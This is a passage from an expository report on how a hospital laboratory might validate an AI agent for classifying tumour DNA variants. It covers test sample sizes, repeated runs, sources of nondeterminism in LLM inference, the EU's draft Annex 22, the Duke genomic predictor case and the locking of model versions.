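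A good agent can also fail the 59-case test. An agent whose true reliability is 99% has only a 55% chance of getting all 59 right. With 93 cases and one failure allowed, its chance of passing rises to 76%. The laboratory has to choose between these designs before it starts. If it begins with 59 cases and adds 34 more only if there is one failure, an agent that is only 95% reliable has a 7.5% chance of passing, instead of the intended maximum of 5%.

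The guidelines rule out other ways of turning a failed test into a pass. Jennings and colleagues want the laboratory director to approve a written protocol, including the acceptance criteria, before validation begins. If a pipeline misses a variant in a sound sample, Roy and colleagues don't allow the laboratory to replace the sample. The laboratory must either change the pipeline and fully revalidate it, or state the limitation in its clinical reports.

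### The assumptions behind the formula

The formula holds only if, as Jennings and colleagues state, the cases are independent and represent the patients the laboratory will test. It also requires a system that doesn't change and cases with a clear right answer. All four conditions are harder to meet with an agent.

Whether test cases are independent depends on what the laboratory counts as a case. Roy and colleagues count variants, and one tumour can supply many of them. Even with a fixed pipeline, variants from one tumour share the quality of that sample, and with an agent they may also share a decision. If the agent chooses one filter for the whole tumour, it may find all the mutations or lose dozens at once, depending on whether the filter is right. In the extreme case, 59 correct variants from one tumour are evidence of only one good decision. The hospital should therefore count tumours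 when the agent plans each analysis as a whole. It can come closer to counting variants if, as in AVA, a separate sub-agent judges each variant.

Test cases have to represent the requests an agent will receive as well as the samples. Jennings and colleagues recommend including each sample type in proportion to its expected share of routine work, with extra samples of any type known to cause trouble, such as tissue stored in paraffin. A pipeline receives its instructions in one fixed format, but doctors may word the same request to an agent in many ways. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers who tested 14 models report that agents often cope with technical faults but fail when someone rephrases an instruction without changing its meaning. The hospital can either include a sample of its doctors' wordings in the test or have doctors submit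 requests on a standard form, so that the wording doesn't vary.

Roy and colleagues require a laboratory to lock the pipeline's configuration and software versions during validation. For an agent, the lock has to cover all five parts, including the model. If a supplier updates the model after case 40 of 59, the laboratory has 40 results for one system and 19 for another, and neither set is large enough. Larger test sets take longer to complete, so an update is more likely to interrupt them.

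Wrong answer keys are especially damaging when the laboratory allows no failures. If one key in a hundred is wrong, a perfect agent has a 45% chance of failing a 59-case test because at least one key is wrong. The Princeton researchers found errors in the grading of τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for agents. When they kept only tasks with verified answers, almost all the agents scored better on predictability, which measures how well an agent recognises when it is likely to fail. Specialists often disagree on doubtful tumour variants, so the laboratory should settle those answers before the test. Jennings and colleagues warn that resolving discrepancies afterwards biases the result.

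### Running the same case several times

Repeated runs on the same tumour are not independent tests. The agent will probably succeed every time if the tumour is easy, and may fail every time if it contains a misleading artefact. Because an agent's answers vary, a laboratory might run each of its 59 cases five times, but it should not count these runs as 295 independent tests, which would be almost enough for 99% reliability in the table above.

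Statisticians measure this similarity with the within-case correlation, r. It is the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between cases, and the remaining 1 − r comes from differences between runs of the same case. When the laboratory averages m runs on each of n cases, only the run-to-run part shrinks with m. The variance of the overall average is therefore proportional to:

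(1/n) × [r + (1 − r)/m] = [1 + (m − 1)r] / nm

A set of independent tests would have a variance proportional to 1 divided by their number. Turning the expression upside down therefore gives the number of independent tests that would be equally informative:

effective sample size = nm / (1 + (m − 1)r)

The 295 runs count as 295 tests if r is 0, but as only 59 if r is 1, because the repeats then add nothing. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured r in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* They had 16 language models attempt 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem under each of two prompts. The median r was 0.744, and on average about 80% of the problems had the same outcome on all five runs. With that value of r, the hospital's 295 runs count as 295 / 3.976, or about 74 independent tests. Even an unlimited number of runs on the same 59 cases would count as only 59 / 0.744, or about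 79.

This value of r may be too high for an agent, because Zhou and colleagues tested models that wrote each program in a single attempt, with relatively little randomness in the output. Agents take many steps, so their runs have more chances to diverge. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) reports values between 0.304 and 0.774 for different models on GAIA, a set of tasks for general-purpose agents. At r = 0.304, the hospital's runs would be equivalent to about 133 tests, still far short of 299. The hospital can estimate r for its own agent with a small pilot. Zhou and colleagues recommend two or three runs per case and using the rest of the budget for new cases.

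Counting every run as a separate test makes the results look more certain than they are. In Zhou and colleagues' data, it made confidence intervals about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) ran agents five times on each of 15 tasks and found that intervals based on single attempts were typically about 1.5 times too narrow. It instead resampled whole tasks, keeping all five attempts at each task together. A hospital could do the same with tumours, though it would need a reasonable number of them. *GYROval* (2026), which applies survey statistics to language models, gives about 50 groups as a standard minimum for a related method, which tends to understate uncertainty with fewer.

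The right interval also depends on what the laboratory wants to know. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on a particular set of questions, from generalized accuracy, or performance on the wider population of similar questions. A hospital needs to know generalized accuracy because its future patients' tumours aren't in the test set. Repeated runs can give a very precise estimate of benchmark accuracy, but they provide little information about how the agent will perform on tumours it hasn't seen.

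*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the full report from NIST, uses a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question and separates variation between questions from variation between runs. The model can give narrower intervals from the same data, but it requires more assumptions and needs some failures in the data. If an agent succeeds on all 295 runs, the laboratory cannot estimate r, and the cautious choice is to count 59 cases.

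### Average success and success on every run

An agent with an average success rate of 95% may be much less likely to succeed on all five runs of the same case. If every case is equally hard and the runs are independent, the chance is 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 0.77. But if the agent always succeeds on 95% of cases and always fails on the rest, the chance is still 0.95.

*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) discusses the beta-binomial model, which can describe the agents in between by giving each case its own chance of success. The last column below shows the model's figures for an agent with a 95% average.

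| Within-case correlation r | Effective sample size of 59 cases run five times | Cases on which all five runs succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 295 | 77% |
| 0.304 (lowest GAIA value) | 133 | 86% |
| 0.744 (Zhou and colleagues' median) | 74 | 92% |
| 1 | 59 | 95% |

A low r makes repeated runs more informative but the agent's failures harder to predict. The Princeton researchers prefer an agent that fails on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks, because users can work around those tasks. For example, if the hospital's agent always failed on old paraffin samples, the laboratory could send those samples to a specialist. It couldn't do this if the agent failed on different tumours each time.

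The figure the hospital needs depends on how it will use the agent. If the agent runs once per tumour, its average success rate shows how likely a result is to be wrong. Success on every run matters if the laboratory may analyse a sample again, perhaps after a relapse or for a second opinion, and doctors expect the same answer. The same arithmetic applies within a single report. If a tumour has five doubtful variants and the agent judges each independently with 95% reliability, the chance that the whole report is right is again only 77%.

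To test consistency, the laboratory can count a case as a success only if all five runs are right. The formula for 59 cases then needs no correction for repeated runs, because each tumour contributes one result. If all 59 cases pass, the laboratory can be 95% confident that the agent would get all five runs right on at least 95% of similar tumours.

### How a broad use multiplies the test cases

An overall figure can hide poor performance on a subgroup. Suppose five of the hospital's 59 tumours were stored in paraffin and the agent got all five right. By the same formula, this shows with 95% confidence only that its reliability on paraffin samples is at least 55%.

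Jennings and colleagues expect performance to differ considerably by sample type, variant type and the proportion of DNA that carries the mutation, and they want laboratories to establish performance for each factor. *Integration of next-generation sequencing in clinical diagnostic molecular pathology laboratories*, a European expert opinion, also recommends measuring performance for each sample type and for the range of mutations the test covers. It adds that the number of variants tested should reflect the size of the panel.

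The number of test cases grows quickly because these factors multiply. If the hospital accepts three sample types, three variant types and two bands of VAF, it has 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 subgroups. At 59 mutations each, it needs 1,062 mutations, plus a similar number of artefacts if it wants equally strong evidence that the agent rejects them. If performance may also differ among four kinds of cancer, there are 72 subgroups and 4,248 mutations. Even an agent with 99.9% reliability in every subgroup would have only a 35% chance of getting all 1,062 mutations right.

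The AMP/CAP guidelines call for 59 variants of each type, not 59 cases for every combination, and one sample can count towards several requirements. In the example with 18 subgroups, 177 well-chosen mutations could cover each sample type, variant type and VAF band at least 59 times. This smaller number relies on extrapolation. A laboratory that has tested deletions in fresh tissue and single-letter changes in paraffin might reasonably infer how a fixed pipeline will handle deletions in paraffin, because the pipeline applies the same steps to all of them. The inference is weaker for an agent, which may respond to that combination with a filter it has never used before. Testing each of the agent's 180 possible pipelines on 59 cases instead would take the hospital 10,620 runs.

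Narrowing the intended use is the easiest way to reduce this burden, because it removes subgroups without requiring new technology. For example, the hospital could limit its agent to "doubtful single-letter variants in fresh biopsies, with a VAF of 5–10% and a depth of at least 200". That leaves one subgroup, which would need 59 mutations and 59 artefacts for 95% reliability, or 299 of each for 99%. Specialists would still handle everything else, including open-ended requests.

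Under CLIA, CMS allows a laboratory to report only results within the range it has verified, and Jennings and colleagues say that laboratories should reject specimen types they haven't validated. The agent should likewise receive only cases within its validated limits, so ordinary software should check the sample type, variant type, VAF and depth first. If the agent itself decided which cases were within its limits, the hospital would have to validate that decision too. The laboratory can later add paraffin samples or small deletions one group at a time, once it has collected enough known cases of each from its specialists' routine work.

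## Repeatability and systems that give varying answers

Even if the hospital limits its agent to one kind of doubtful variant, the agent may call the same variant real one day and an artefact the next. Whether that rules the agent out depends on which of four properties the laboratory needs.

A system is deterministic if identical inputs always produce identical outputs. Repeatability is how closely results agree when the same system analyses the same sample again under the same conditions. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when the conditions change, for example when another laboratory uses a different instrument. A result is correct if it matches the truth. Each of these four properties can hold without the other three.

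| Property that holds | Example in which the other three fail |
|---|---|
| Determinism | A program sets its VAF cutoff from all the tumours in a batch. An identical batch would give an identical list, but the laboratory never gets the same batch twice, so one tumour's list keeps changing, and the cutoff often hides a real mutation. |
| Repeatability | One laboratory measures a mutation's VAF as 12.0%, 12.1% and 12.0%. Another laboratory gets 5%, and the true value is 8%. |
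| Reproducibility | Two hospitals each run an agent 100 times on the same artefact, and in both the agent accepts it as real about 60 times. The rates agree, but single verdicts vary and most are wrong. |
| Correctness | An agent recognises a real mutation on one run, then misses it on the next run and at another hospital. |

The reproducibility example works only because it compares rates. If single results agreed across laboratories, they would also have to agree within each one.

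### Methods that vary and software that should not

Laboratories routinely validate methods whose results vary. A technician who measures the same blood sample twice on a working instrument may get cholesterol readings of 198 and 203 mg/dL. ISO/IEC 17025 allows results to vary, but it requires the laboratory to validate its method for the intended use and to evaluate the measurement uncertainty, which is the spread of values that the result could reasonably represent.

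To do this, the laboratory lists the sources of variation and expresses each as a standard deviation. If the sources are independent, it combines them as follows:

u = √(u₁² + u₂² + u₃²)

Suppose repeat readings contribute 2 mg/dL of uncertainty, day-to-day differences contribute 3, and the calibration material contributes 1.5. The combined uncertainty is √(2² + 3² + 1.5²), or about 3.9 mg/dL. Laboratories usually double this to get a range that covers about 95% of results, so a reading of 200 becomes 200 ± 8 mg/dL. That is precise enough if doctors start treatment at 240, but not if they start at 205. If a method doesn't allow a rigorous calculation, the standard allows an estimate based on theory or practical experience.

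Human readers also give varying answers, including the specialists who judge doubtful variants. In *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, Drapeau (2026) points out that drug makers handle this by training staff, writing procedures, monitoring performance and naming the person responsible for each decision. They have never demanded that people become deterministic. They also validate cell-based potency assays, which measure a medicine's strength by its effect on living cells and naturally give variable results.

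Software validation, by contrast, developed around conventional programs, which perform the same operations on the same data, so a tester needs only one run per input. FDA's 2002 guidance treats the expected result as an essential part of every software test case. If the output differs from it, the developer looks for a defect rather than averaging out the difference. Because output is identical from run to run, the developer can also easily check an update by rerunning old cases and comparing the files character by character.

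An agent that gives different outputs for the same input undermines both practices. One run isn't enough to show how the agent handles that input, and a change in output after an update may come from the update or from chance.

### Why language models vary

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the most likely token, which should make the output deterministic.

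In practice, a model often gives different answers to the same request, even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the American AI company Thinking Machines, describes an experiment with Qwen3-235B, a model with publicly available weights. The company sent it the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

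The cause is rounding, which can make a computer's result depend on the order of operations. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding wipes out the 0.1. If it first subtracts 10²⁰ from itself and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The model's probabilities therefore shift very slightly with the load on the server, and where two tokens are almost equally likely, the shift can change which one comes first. The server is deterministic, because exactly the same set of requests would return exactly the same outputs, but its answers to a single user aren't repeatable, because no user controls what the others send.

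Thinking Machines then rewrote the affected calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. The rewritten calculations ran more slowly. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved version, which the developers had made little effort to optimise.

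The repair holds only for a given set of hardware and software. Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that the number and version of the processors can also change a model's responses. The effect was especially strong in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, because a small rounding difference near the start can change the rest of the chain. Both of Feynman's birthplaces are right, since Queens is part of New York City, but a similar difference in an agent's output could change which filter it applies.

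An agent's environment also changes. A public database may reclassify a variant overnight, or a tool may time out on a busy machine, causing the agent to try a different method.

| Cause of variation | How a laboratory can remove it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of tokens | Set the temperature to zero | Repeated runs can no longer reveal which cases the agent finds doubtful |
| Batching on the server | Use calculations that don't depend on the batch | About 1.6 times the computing time in Thinking Machines' test, and the laboratory or its supplier must modify the server |
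| Different processors or software | Keep the same machines and versions | Upgrades and replacements become harder |
| Changing tools and databases | Fix the tools' versions and keep dated copies of the databases | The copies go out of date, so a patient may miss a newly recognised treatment |

A hospital that did all of this would have a deterministic agent, but only identical inputs would be guaranteed to give identical outputs. If a doctor writes "which mutations does this tumour have?" instead of "list this tumour's mutations", the agent may respond with a different analysis. In most assays, a small change in the sample gives a small change in the result, so slightly more cholesterol gives a slightly higher reading. The Princeton researchers found, when they rephrased instructions, that small changes in wording don't reliably produce small changes in output.

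Determinism can hide a problem. Suppose an agent judges a variant correctly in 60% of runs at its normal sampling temperature. At temperature zero it gives the same answer every time, possibly the wrong one, and repeated runs no longer show that its judgement of this variant is unstable. The laboratory would learn more by deliberately varying the wording of the prompt. Chemists do something similar when they change an incubator's temperature slightly to see whether a method still works, and ISO/IEC 17025 lists such robustness tests as a validation technique.

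### The EU's draft Annex 22

European drug regulators have proposed making determinism a condition of using AI. Their July 2025 draft of Annex 22 would add a chapter on artificial intelligence to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules for making medicines. According to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, a working group of inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) drafted the annex with PIC/S, an international cooperation scheme for medicines inspectorates. The annex wouldn't apply to a hospital laboratory that reads tumour DNA, but the laboratory faces the same problem if its AI system gives varying answers.

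PIC/S's *Annex 22* covers models trained on data and used in critical applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only static models, which don't learn during use, with deterministic output. Generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". Manufacturers may use them for other work if qualified staff make sure the outputs suit the purpose.

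The draft's requirements for the models it allows resemble those for a sequencing pipeline. The manufacturer must describe the intended use, including rare kinds of input, and approve the acceptance criteria before testing starts. The model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces. The test data must cover every subgroup, and developers must not have had access to the test data. The system must record which features of the data led to each decision, and the manufacturer should consider having it report "undecided" when its confidence is very low.

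The word "agent" does not appear in the six pages, as Drapeau notes, but the definitions would still apply to one. An agent built on a language model is generative, and an agent that can take different paths on two runs is probabilistic, so the hospital's agent would fail under both definitions.

### Testing the argument for determinism

The draft gives no reasons for excluding language models. It defines deterministic output, rules out everything else for critical uses and introduces the exclusion with the words "Following the above". The underlying argument appears to be:

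- A critical decision needs a model whose test results will still hold in use.
- Test results hold in use only if identical inputs give identical outputs.
- Generative AI and large language models may give different outputs for identical inputs.
- Manufacturers should therefore not use them for critical decisions.

All validation depends on test results holding in use, but the claim that this requires identical outputs is much harder to support. Assays and human readers vary, and laboratories validate them by measuring how much. Under the draft, a human operator may make a decision with a model's help, and the manufacturer should monitor the operator's consistency as in any other manual process. If a person with a measured error rate of 4% may make a decision, excluding a model whose outputs vary but whose measured error rate is 1% requires a reason other than variability, such as more serious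 errors.

Identical outputs don't guarantee that test results carry over, either. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, describes a case in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. A drug company had an AI tool that read reports of production problems and proposed a risk level for each. One site's problems always came out as medium or low, though some should have been rated high. The tool had learned from a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging, so its reports lacked the words, such as "sterile", that the tool associated with danger. Each rating looked plausible to the staff who approved it, and they noticed the pattern only when they compared several months of results. Running the tool twice on each report would probably not have exposed the error, because the tool made it consistently.

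The statement that language models may give varying answers is true of most hosted services but not of every model. A manufacturer could run a model with fixed weights on a server with Thinking Machines' modification. That model would meet the draft's definitions of static and deterministic, but it would still be excluded because the draft excludes language models by name.

The conclusion therefore doesn't follow from the stated premises, but it may have better support elsewhere. Drapeau argues that varying output is only part of the difficulty and names four others:

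- A manufacturer can't show that its test cases were absent from training data it has never seen.
- A model's explanation of its answer is more generated text, and may not describe how the model reached the answer.
- A high probability for a piece of text doesn't mean that the text is true.
- A supplier may change a hosted model without telling its users.

The test data problem is easier to solve than Drapeau suggests, because the draft lets a manufacturer collect the data after training. The hospital could do the same with newly sequenced tumours. A manufacturer can avoid unannounced changes by running its own copy of the model. But a deterministic language model would still give unreliable explanations and poor confidence estimates, which conflict directly with the draft's requirements on features and confidence. These are stronger reasons for caution than the one the draft implies.

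### The consultation and EMA's workshop

The public consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments, according to EMA (2026). Paris (2026), in a report on an industry conference for *European GMP Regulations*, says respondents repeatedly asked that the guidance not ban particular technologies outright. Many preferred rules that depend on how critical the use is and what controls surround it.

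The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025) made this case in detail, asking regulators to allow probabilistic, generative and continuously learning models in critical applications where a manufacturer can justify them by risk. It objected that the draft sorts uses into critical and non-critical, although risk comes in degrees, and that it does not define "direct impact". Industry bodies have an interest in looser rules, but this criticism is fair. FDA's 2026 guidance scales the evidence to the risk, whereas the draft has only two categories.

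ISPE also proposed the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a model assigns to an outcome and the actual result, counted as 1 or 0. An agent that assigns a 90% probability to a variant being real scores 0.01 if it is real and 0.81 if it is not, so the score penalises misplaced confidence. A laboratory could use it for an agent that attaches a probability to each verdict. ISPE suggested measuring relevance and coherence too, but these are less useful for this purpose because a relevant, coherent report can still be wrong.

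EMA took the objections seriously enough to ask for more evidence. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' group, told O'Connell (2026), in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, that the drafters had to decide whether to stop asking if a model is deterministic or probabilistic. They could instead consider its impact on patients and products, and how a manufacturer can reduce the risks. EMA held a workshop on this in 2026, with an open session for experts on 30 June and a closed session for the drafting group on 1 July. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the web page for the event, lists the questions under six topics:

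- **Regulatory pathways:** How could Annex 22 accommodate adaptive and probabilistic models, and how should a manufacturer validate the adaptive ones? What should it consider in high-risk areas where defects are hard to detect?
- **Technical reliability:** How reliably can guardrails, meaning controls placed around a model, prevent, detect or contain invented data and wrong recommendations? What should happen when a guardrail fails?
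- **Human oversight:** How much oversight do people still need to provide once guardrails are in place, and is it enough?
- **Validation over time:** How can guardrails stay effective when the model underneath changes? What test results and failure analyses would justify relying on them?
- **Limits:** Are there critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be sufficient? When does the effort become so large that the manufacturer shouldn't use generative AI at all?
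- **Security and suppliers:** Do existing rules protect AI systems well enough against tampering? What risks arise when a guardrail runs on someone else's computers?

The questions about evidence and limits matter most for the hospital. A guardrail also needs validation, and if it is another language model, its output may vary too. The answers may favour permission. EMA invited academics and other regulators, but EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists industry association representatives as leaders of all six topics.

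The exclusion is not in force. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets the last quarter of 2026 as the target for sending a final text to the European Commission. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting put publication in early 2027. On 4 November 2026, Bhandari still described Annex 22 as a consultation draft whose wording might change.

### Where the comparison with measurement fails

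The case against the draft relies on comparing agents with assays, but this comparison has a weakness. An assay's errors are mostly small. If cholesterol readings have a standard deviation of 4 mg/dL, a reading that is off by 8 is unusual and one that is off by 80 almost never happens, so a doctor can use the standard deviation to judge how far to trust a result. An agent, however, may give the same answer many times and then run a different analysis once.

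Suppose the hospital runs its agent 20 times on one tumour. In 19 runs, it reports 10 mutations. In the other run, it skips the comparison with the patient's healthy tissue and reports 200, most of them harmless inherited variants. The mean is 19.5 and the standard deviation is about 42. No run reported close to 19.5 mutations, and a range of two standard deviations around the mean stretches from below zero to about 104, which excludes the 200-mutation result that the doctor most needs to know about. If the agent makes this mistake in 5% of runs, there is a 36% chance that 20 runs won't include it, in which case the standard deviation would be zero and the agent would look perfectly repeatable.

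Assays are also subject to gross errors, as when a technician swaps two tubes and a patient gets someone else's result. Laboratories handle such errors separately from measurement uncertainty, preventing them with barcodes and catching them with control samples, and a similar separation might work for agents. But a laboratory knows to guard against swapped tubes because swapping them breaks the procedure, whereas an agent that chooses an unsuitable analysis is still doing what it was designed to do.

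### Agreement rates and classes of error

For yes-or-no verdicts, the laboratory can replace the standard deviation with an agreement rate, the share of pairs of runs that reach the same verdict. If an agent accepts a variant in a proportion p of runs, the chance that two runs agree is:

p² + (1 − p)²

An agent that accepts a variant in 90% of runs gives the same answer in 82% of pairs of runs. If it accepts the variant in 50% of runs, the agreement rate is 50%, the lowest possible for an accept-or-reject decision. An agreement rate that sounds moderate may therefore reflect pure chance.

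Easy cases inflate the rate. Suppose an agent ignored the reads and rejected variants at random 95% of the time. Two runs would still agree on 90.5% of variants. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The careless agent scores zero. The laboratory also has to decide what counts as agreement between answers. In Thinking Machines' experiment, the most common text made up less than 8% of the answers, but every answer gave New York as Feynman's birthplace. For tumour reports, the laboratory should compare the lists of mutations and ignore the wording.

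Every disagreement counts equally in an agreement rate, so the laboratory also needs to sort errors by their consequences and set a limit for each class. The limits below are only examples.

| Kind of difference or error | Consequence | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Other wording, same mutations | None | No limit |
| VAF reported as 8% instead of 9% | Usually small | The stated measurement uncertainty |
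| One artefact accepted or one real mutation missed | Possibly the wrong treatment | A maximum rate, such as 5% |
| Wrong reference genome, or no comparison with healthy tissue | The whole list is unreliable | None in testing, and software blocks the report |

This approach directs effort to the worst errors, but somebody has to think of each class of error first. An agent that writes its own scripts may fail in a way that isn't on the list.

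### Repeated runs with a vote

A laboratory can also run the agent several times and take the majority verdict. Suppose the agent judges each variant correctly with a probability of 0.9, independently on each run. The chance that at least three of five runs are right is:

10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ = 0.991

If errors were independent, taking the majority answer from five runs would reduce the error rate from 10% to less than 1%, for five times the computation. But an agent's errors often have a common cause. Suppose it is always wrong about 8% of variants, perhaps because it misreads a certain kind of artefact, and right in about 98% of runs on the rest. Its average accuracy is still 90%, but voting raises this only to 92%, because all five runs make the same mistake on that 8%. Voting can even reduce accuracy. If the agent is right about a difficult variant in only 30% of runs,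 the majority of five will be right about 16% of the time.

Shared errors are likely in practice, since most problems in Zhou and colleagues' programming tests had the same outcome on every run, and some of those outcomes were failures. The hospital could use several different models, but models trained on similar texts may make the same mistakes. Voting also doesn't help with a fully deterministic agent, because five identical runs give the same answer. The hospital would have to vary something, such as the wording of the request, which would also test robustness.

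A 3–2 split in the vote suggests a doubtful case, so the laboratory can report the variant as undecided and pass it to a specialist. There is no such warning when the votes are unanimous but wrong. To find out how often that happens, the hospital has to run the whole voting procedure on variants whose correct answers it already knows.

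## Locked versions and changes made by others

Agreement rates, error limits and test scores describe the version of the agent that the hospital tested. Laboratories keep such figures valid by locking that version, which means finalizing its code, settings, model and data sources before validation and not changing them while it is in use. A laboratory can lock an ordinary pipeline itself, but an agent may also depend on companies and websites that can change their part of it without asking the hospital.

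### The Duke University predictors

A failure at Duke University was a major reason locking became a formal rule for genomic tests. In 2006, Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues published a method for predicting which chemotherapy would work for a patient. They compared laboratory-grown cancer cells that were especially sensitive to a drug with cells that were especially resistant to it, and picked the genes whose activity differed most. They used these genes to build a model that classified patients' tumours. Doctors at the MD Anderson Cancer Center wanted to use the method, so two statisticians there, Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, tried to reproduce the results.

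Baggerly and Coombes (2009), in *Deriving Chemosensitivity from Cell Lines*, had to work backwards from the data because the published description of the Duke team's analysis was incomplete. They found simple errors in the analyses of one drug after another. For doxorubicin, only 84 of the 122 test samples were distinct, and some were labeled both sensitive and resistant. The Duke team posted a corrected list, which again contained duplicates with contradictory labels. For pemetrexed, the team had swapped the labels "sensitive" and "resistant", so an accurate model would have recommended the drug to the wrong patients.

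The procedure also changed between studies. Most cancer patients receive several drugs, so the team had to combine the predictions for single drugs into one score. Baggerly and Coombes inferred three different rules, where P is the predicted probability that a tumour is sensitive to a drug:

- Four drugs: P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + P₄ − P₁P₂P₃P₄
- Two drugs: the larger of P₁ and P₂
- Three drugs: ⅝(P₁ + P₂ + P₃) − ¼

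If every drug had a probability of 0.5, these rules would give 1.94, 0.5 and 0.69. A probability can't exceed 1, so the team rescaled the four-drug scores afterwards. The two-drug and three-drug rules come from a later paper presented as a validation of the combined approach, but which rule it validated is unclear.

Duke was already using the predictors to choose chemotherapy for patients in three trials. The trials opened in 2007 and 2008 and enrolled 127 people, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012). Duke suspended them in October 2009 after questions from the US National Cancer Institute (NCI), and restarted them in early 2010 after two outside statisticians judged the approach viable. University leaders had not given the statisticians a new report from Baggerly about mislabelled samples, because they feared it would bias the review. Duke suspended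 the trials again in July 2010, and ended them over the following months after finding that some of the validation data were corrupt. With the correct data, the cisplatin predictor no longer appeared to work.

NCI had seen results change in a related Duke test, which predicted whether lung cancer would return. The *Summary of comments of Dr. Lisa McShane (NCI)* (2011) records that NCI sent Potti data without the patients' outcomes, and that the first predictions pointed in the wrong direction. After several more analyses, a new set looked promising. The team explained that it had adjusted the data separately for each laboratory. About 70% of the predictions for samples new to the team had reversed, compared with 20–30% for samples it had used before, yet the team said the model had not changed. NCI had no locked version to check that claim against. It allowed a trial to go ahead only on condition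 that the test would not influence anyone's treatment.

The Institute of Medicine committee, which NCI had asked for recommendations, called for developers to lock the computational procedures before validation, so that they are "recorded and no longer changed". Its definition of these procedures covers the processing of raw data as well as the final formula, so it would have included the laboratory-by-laboratory adjustment. The committee also drew a "bright line" before any trial that assesses a test's usefulness. If the test is changed after that line, it must go through validation again, and the ethics board must give approval.

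Locking Duke's predictors would have let outsiders test one definite procedure and prevented the team from adjusting it after seeing the results. Locking alone would not have made the predictors work, because a locked model with reversed labels consistently produces wrong recommendations, and corrupt validation data can make it look accurate.

### The rule for sequencing pipelines

Roy and colleagues apply the same idea to pipelines. If validation results show that a pipeline must be modified, the laboratory returns to the tuning stage and then starts validation again. Once the pipeline is in service, their recommendation 17 requires supplemental validation after a significant change to any component. A new specimen type, variant type or intended use requires a new validation designed for it.

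Roy and colleagues don't define a significant change, because they consider it impossible to list all the ways a pipeline may change. They leave the decision to a qualified molecular professional, who must "fully understand every change" and choose how much to revalidate. A one-line change may therefore require only modest revalidation. They also require each modified pipeline to have its own identifier and a record of every component's version and developer.

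Laboratories have since made this routine. *Recommendations for bioinformatics in clinical practice* (Lavrichenko, Engdal and colleagues, 2025) gives recommendations that 13 clinical units in northern Europe agreed on unanimously. The units record every code change in version-control software and package each program in a container with the other software it needs. They define success before making a change. For a minor release, they suggest testing the altered parts, then checking that everything else still works, then running the whole pipeline from start to finish. A laboratory may accept a new release that misses a variant the old one found if performance improves overall.

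### What the hospital would have to lock

An agent has more parts than a pipeline, and the hospital controls only some of them.

| Part | How it can change | Who controls it | How to lock it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The supplier retrains or replaces the model | The supplier, or the hospital if it runs its own copy | Keep a copy of the weights, or rent a dated version |
| Serving software and hardware | The supplier compresses the model to save money, or changes its servers | Whoever runs the model | Fix the software and machines; this is impossible from outside |
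| System instructions | Hospital staff edit the prompt, or the supplier adds its own hidden text | The hospital, and sometimes the supplier | Use version control for the hospital's part |
| Tools, such as aligners | Developers release new versions | The hospital, which decides when to install them | Package fixed versions in containers |
| Reference databases | Curators reclassify variants | The organisation that runs the database | Use a dated copy |
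| Retrieved web pages | Owners edit or delete them | Anyone with a website | Save copies, or block access |

The agent's memory also belongs on the list, although there the agent itself makes the changes.

A supplier can alter a model's behaviour by changing its own instructions to the model, even if the weights stay the same. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) cites three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates altered the instructions given to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X.

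Web pages are the hardest part to lock, and a hospital has little reason to let an agent use them to judge doubtful variants. Nearly all the units in Lavrichenko and colleagues' survey run their pipelines on computers with no internet connection, mainly to protect patients' data. This blocks both live web pages and any model that runs on a supplier's servers, so a laboratory that follows this practice can use an agent only if it runs the model itself.

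### Silent updates and retirement

A hospital that rents a model sends requests to an endpoint, the address of the supplier's model. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that a supplier can update the weights, safety policies and servers behind an endpoint without changing the address. The model named in a laboratory's validation file may then differ from the one that evaluates its patients' variants. *Silent Updates* (2026) identifies this gap in compliance documents generally.

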